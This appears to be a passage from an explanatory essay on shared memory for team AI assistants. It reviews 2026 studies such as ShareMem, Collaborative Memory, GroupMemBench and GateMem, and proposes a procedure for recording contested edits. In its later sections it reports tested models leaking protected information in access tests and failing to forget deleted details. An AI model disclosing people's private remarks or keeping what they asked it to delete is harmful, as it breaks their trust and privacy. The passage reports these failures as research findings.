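ShareMem, a system presented in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), divides memory more simply. Users share procedures, but each user's preferences stay in a store that only their own agent can search. A shared entry might contain the step "check how the user names files", and the agent then looks up the answer for the person it is serving. The agent can search the preferences again during a task if it needs another one.

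ShareMem first updates a user's own collection of experience, then passes only the resulting changes to the shared pool. In a coding test, this produced pools of 40, 17 and 1 entries, while a version that only added entries accumulated more than 460 each time and scored worse.

The researchers tested four language models on three benchmarks. On the web navigation benchmark, which involved no preferences, sharing experience raised the share of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 points. The table shows scores out of 100 for two of the models on the other two benchmarks, one covering personal services such as deliveries and travel, and the other covering coding to a user's requirements.

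| What the agent could use | Services, Qwen | Services, Gemma | Coding, Qwen | Coding, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.0 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| The user's preferences | 26.9 | 17.5 | 59.8 | 56.9 |
| The user's preferences and experience | 26.9 | 18.3 | 66.4 | 56.2 |
| The same, plus others' experience (ShareMem) | 29.1 | 19.7 | 69.3 | 57.6 |
| The same, plus others' preferences | 25.9 | 18.2 | 67.4 | 50.1 |

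Most of the improvement came from knowing the user's own preferences. Adding other people's experience helped a little, but adding their preferences cancelled that gain. The software labelled those preferences with their owners' names, told the agent not to follow them in place of the user's own, and reserved seven of the ten retrieval slots for the current user. These measures didn't reliably stop agents from misapplying other people's preferences. Among the failed tasks where the agent had seen such preferences, Hu and colleagues confirmed misapplication in about 3.4% on each benchmark, and in 11% for Gemma on coding.

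Sharing experience also helped only when users lacked their own. In web navigation, the gain was 4.1 points when users had no experience with the website, 1.3 when they had it for about half the tasks, and zero when nearly all of them had it. Three colleagues who write the same announcements every month may gain little from pooling their experience.

ShareMem looks up the preferences of whoever is using the agent, which works for a private task but would favour the requester in a shared document. Keeping preferences specific to each person prevents one colleague's habits from being applied to another's work, but it can't determine what a document they share should look like.

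### Who may read an entry

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, deal with permissions. Their system has a private store for each user and a shared one, and every entry carries a permanent record of when it was made, who contributed it, which agents took part and which files or tools they used. Write *A(m)* for the agents behind entry *m* and *R(m)* for the resources. An agent *a* that is serving user *u* at time *t* can draw on the entry only if

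*A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)*

An agent can use an entry for a user only if the user currently has access to every agent that helped make the entry, and the agent currently has access to everything the entry drew on. If Ben's entry came from the legal department's folder and Chloe's agent can't open that folder, it can't use the entry in her drafts. Because the check uses today's permissions, withdrawing access to the folder also blocks existing entries that drew on it. Separate rules for writing can remove names or sensitive details before an entry is saved to the shared store.

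These checks are necessary, but they control only who sees an entry. Ana, Ben and Chloe can all open the announcement, so all three might have permission to read the entry "write summaries of 80 words", but that permission doesn't indicate whose summaries should be that short.

### When two people correct the same paragraph

The tests of MIXUA and ShareMem gave each user separate tasks. Two simulated users might want different date formats, but they never had to write the same date in a shared document. The tests therefore don't show what an assistant should store after Ben deletes a phrase and Chloe restores it.

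Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *GroupMemBench*, come closer by simulating workplace group chats in which people disagree and change decisions. They point out that existing memory systems usually settle a conflict by overwriting the older statement, when they should keep both speakers' views. The best system answered 46.0% of questions correctly, and none scored above 27.1% on questions about changed decisions. A plain keyword search of the original messages scored 43.2% overall, better than four of the five specialised memory systems. The researchers kept only questions that an ordinary search-based agent had failed to answer correctly, so these scores understate how well the systems would do in everyday use. Still, they are a good reason to keep people's original words as well as a model's summary of them. The system in *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) keeps both, storing messages with their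 speakers' names alongside separate summaries for each person and for the group.

Some newer designs include a team scope. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), entries record who wrote them and can be marked as contradictory, but the system resolves contradictions by time order and policy. Time order alone would favour Chloe because she typed last. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) treats the team's entries as authoritative when they conflict with an individual's, which suits a joint announcement but not an email that Chloe signs herself. The benchmark in *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) includes disagreements between members only if the conversation later resolves them, so it can't test how an assistant handles unresolved ones.

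### A procedure for contested corrections

A team could combine the useful parts of these designs as follows:

1. Record both corrections in their authors' own words, with each author's name, the version they were editing, the reason they gave and the outcome. If somebody gave no reason, leave it blank.
2. Don't treat the record as a rule. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) has a useful ranking for this, in which an item can be a description, an attribute, a preference, a rule or a permission. A description establishes only that somebody said something. Ben's deletion and Chloe's restoration both start at that level.
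3. If the difference is one of taste, store each preference under the person who holds it.
4. If someone with the right to decide has settled the matter, or the team has voted, store the result under the document, with the name of whoever settled it. Store it under the team only if they say it applies more widely.
5. If nobody has settled it, mark it as open and keep both positions. An assistant that meets an open entry should ask, or use the safer wording, and should never pick the side with more edits.
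6. Give each entry an end date or an event that ends it, and let the people it affects contest it.

The assistant can fill in most of this itself and ask one question when a conflict ends, such as "Should I apply this to all our advertising, or just this launch?" Ben's answer would distinguish between the four lessons in his deletion while he still remembers why he made it. Factual claims need a further check before everyone relies on them. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) lets a judge admit a claim, ask for better evidence, keep the claim private or abstain. The assistant should wait for the test report before it saves "Our product is twice as fast as the last model" for everyone to use.

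Suppose Ben answers that his ruling covers all advertising. The team has also voted two to one for "the customer" in its announcements, and Ana and Ben still disagree about refunds. The assistant would then store these entries:

| Entry | Applies to | Who settled it | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superlatives without a test report | The team's advertising | Ben, who decides legal claims | When Ben or his successor withdraws it |
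| "Twice as fast as our last model" | This launch | Ana, from wordings Ben allowed | When the next model comes out |
| Summary of 80 words | The box on the website | Ana | When the box changes size |
| Summary of about 120 words | Chloe's customer emails | Chloe's own preference | When she changes it |
| "The customer" | The team's announcements | Vote, with Chloe against | At the next launch |
| "You" | What Chloe writes under her own name | Chloe's own preference | When she changes it |
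| Refunds within 30 days (Ana) or 14 (Ben) | This product | Nobody yet | Open, and Ana is to get a decision by Friday |

The three openings leave no entry, because the team chose one for this announcement and learned nothing about the next.

A simple way to test the entries is to use them on later requests and compare the results with those from two more basic memories. One is a shared list that keeps only the latest instruction on each subject, which for refunds is Ben's. The other keeps a separate list for each person and has no team entries.

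| Later request | Shared list | Separate lists | The procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe writes to a customer under her own name | "The customer", which she doesn't want | "You" | "You" |
| Chloe wants a summary for a customer email | 80 words, because of a box on the website | 120 words | 120 words |
| Chloe wants an advertisement with "the lightest in its class" | Asks for a test report | Writes the claim | Asks for a test report |
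| Ana answers a customer's question about refunds | 14 days | 30 days, but 14 if Ben answers | Reports that the question is open |

Separate lists are most dangerous for refunds, because two customers with the same question would get different promises. The shared list fails when a rule made for one purpose is applied to another.

However, the right answers here come straight from the team's decisions, so the exercise shows only that the entries contain enough information. A model still has to file them correctly and find them again. Yang, Lai and colleagues traced most errors to retrieval, with systems failing to find the necessary message for 41% to 79% of questions. Ordinary software should look up the few rules that apply to a particular document and put them in the assistant's instructions every time.

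The procedure can also leave some cases unclear. If Ana asks for slides for a sales meeting, it isn't obvious whether they count as advertising, so the assistant has to ask Ben.

A team could run a better test on its own files. The assistant would work through a year's documents in order, storing entries from the first six months and then drafting each later document twice, once with those entries and once without. Each person would correct both drafts without knowing which was which. The team should compare the amount of editing person by person, because an average could hide that the memory saves Ana an hour but adds two hours to Chloe's work. The drafts made without memory matter most, because memory built from pooled edits can be worse than no memory, as happened in CIPHER's tests.

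### When entries should end

Suppose there is a chance *c* each month that a preference goes out of date. After *n* months, the chance that it's wrong is

*1 − (1 − c)ⁿ*

By the earlier rule, asking one person is worthwhile once that chance passes 10%. That happens in the fourth month if *c* is 3% and in the eleventh if *c* is 1%. The assistant should wait until somebody next needs the entry and then ask whether it still holds, because people don't want a monthly batch of questions about old preferences.

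An entry tied to an event is better than one tied to a date. Ana's 80-word limit, for example, should last as long as the website box it was set for. A legal rule like Ben's should instead come up for review, and if he is on holiday at the time, it should stay in force until he or someone with the same authority has looked at it.

Each draft should list the memory entries that shaped it, along with who settled each one, because people can't contest an entry they don't know was used.

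Chloe should be able to delete an entry about her own taste without giving a reason, since she is the authority on it. If she contests a rule that someone else settled, the limits described earlier on reopening a decision apply. Until the dispute is resolved, the assistant should mark the entry as contested and use the safer wording.

### Early editors, private remarks and people who leave

An assistant's memory can turn the first user's habits into the team's habits. Suppose only Ana uses the assistant in the first month, and it stores "keep summaries under 80 words" for the whole team. It then writes 20 short summaries, and busy colleagues leave 15 of them unedited. An assistant that counts an unedited draft as approval, as CIPHER does, would treat those 15 as further evidence that the team wants short summaries, although it wrote them short because of the stored entry.

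*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that bias in stored experience spreads to later agents that share the memory, and that no level of this contamination was safe. Hu and colleagues also found that poor lessons do more harm when agents share a memory. When they built the memory from agents' own attempts at tasks instead of human demonstrations, the proportion of correct steps fell by 5.9 points with a shared memory and by 1.5 points with separate ones.

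The assistant can avoid most cases of mistaking Ana's preference for the group's by storing it under her name until her colleagues agree to it. If the stored preference shaped a draft, the assistant should not treat approval of that draft as evidence that others share the preference. It should also occasionally write a draft without the preference to see what people do. Counting how many people make an edit, rather than how many times it is made, keeps frequent editors from having too much influence, but it doesn't help when only one person has used the assistant so far.

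Private remarks are harder to contain, partly because the procedure includes asking for reasons. Suppose Ben tells the assistant privately that he wants no superlatives because a regulator is investigating the company. The assistant should record the rule in the team's memory, but include only as much of the reason as Ben agrees to share, perhaps "legal reasons, ask Ben". A sudden ban on superlatives might still make colleagues wonder.

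Models can't yet keep such information private on their own. *GateMem* (2026) tested shared memories in simulated hospitals, offices, schools and households. In the office simulation, GPT-5.4, given the whole history, answered 89.6% of legitimate questions properly, but it disclosed protected information or otherwise failed to hold back in 33.9% of access tests. Filtering the history by who was asking cut those failures to 19.9%, but it also cut proper answers to 76.0%.

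Withholding private material from the model is safer. *AIM* (2026) describes a system that blocks private entries in the search index, so that a search for another user can't return them. MIXUA's separation of writers also worked well when tested with planted private facts, with at most 0.02% of checks finding one where it shouldn't have been. Both methods depend on recognising what is private. Chloe wouldn't want Ben to read a remark like "Ben deletes everything fun", even though it contains no address or account number.

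When somebody leaves, the access rules in *Collaborative Memory* can stop them from reading the team's entries, but their own entries can keep affecting what everyone else writes. If Ben leaves, the assistant should immediately stop using his personal preferences in joint documents. He made his ruling on superlatives as a lawyer, so it should stay until the next lawyer confirms or withdraws it. The vote for "the customer" was two to one with Ben in the majority, so without him it's a tie, and Ana and Chloe should decide again.

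Ben may also ask the assistant to forget what he told it. In *GateMem*'s office tests, GPT-5.4 with the full history failed to do this properly in 4.5% of cases, and the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 64.9%. Models sometimes confirmed a deleted detail when somebody asked a yes-or-no question about it. The tests covered only the assistant's answers, so a detail that never came up again could still be in a database or a summary. Merged entries make deletion harder, because one sentence may combine what Ben said with what Ana said. If the assistant has kept their original words under their own names, it can delete Ben's and rewrite the entry from Ana's.
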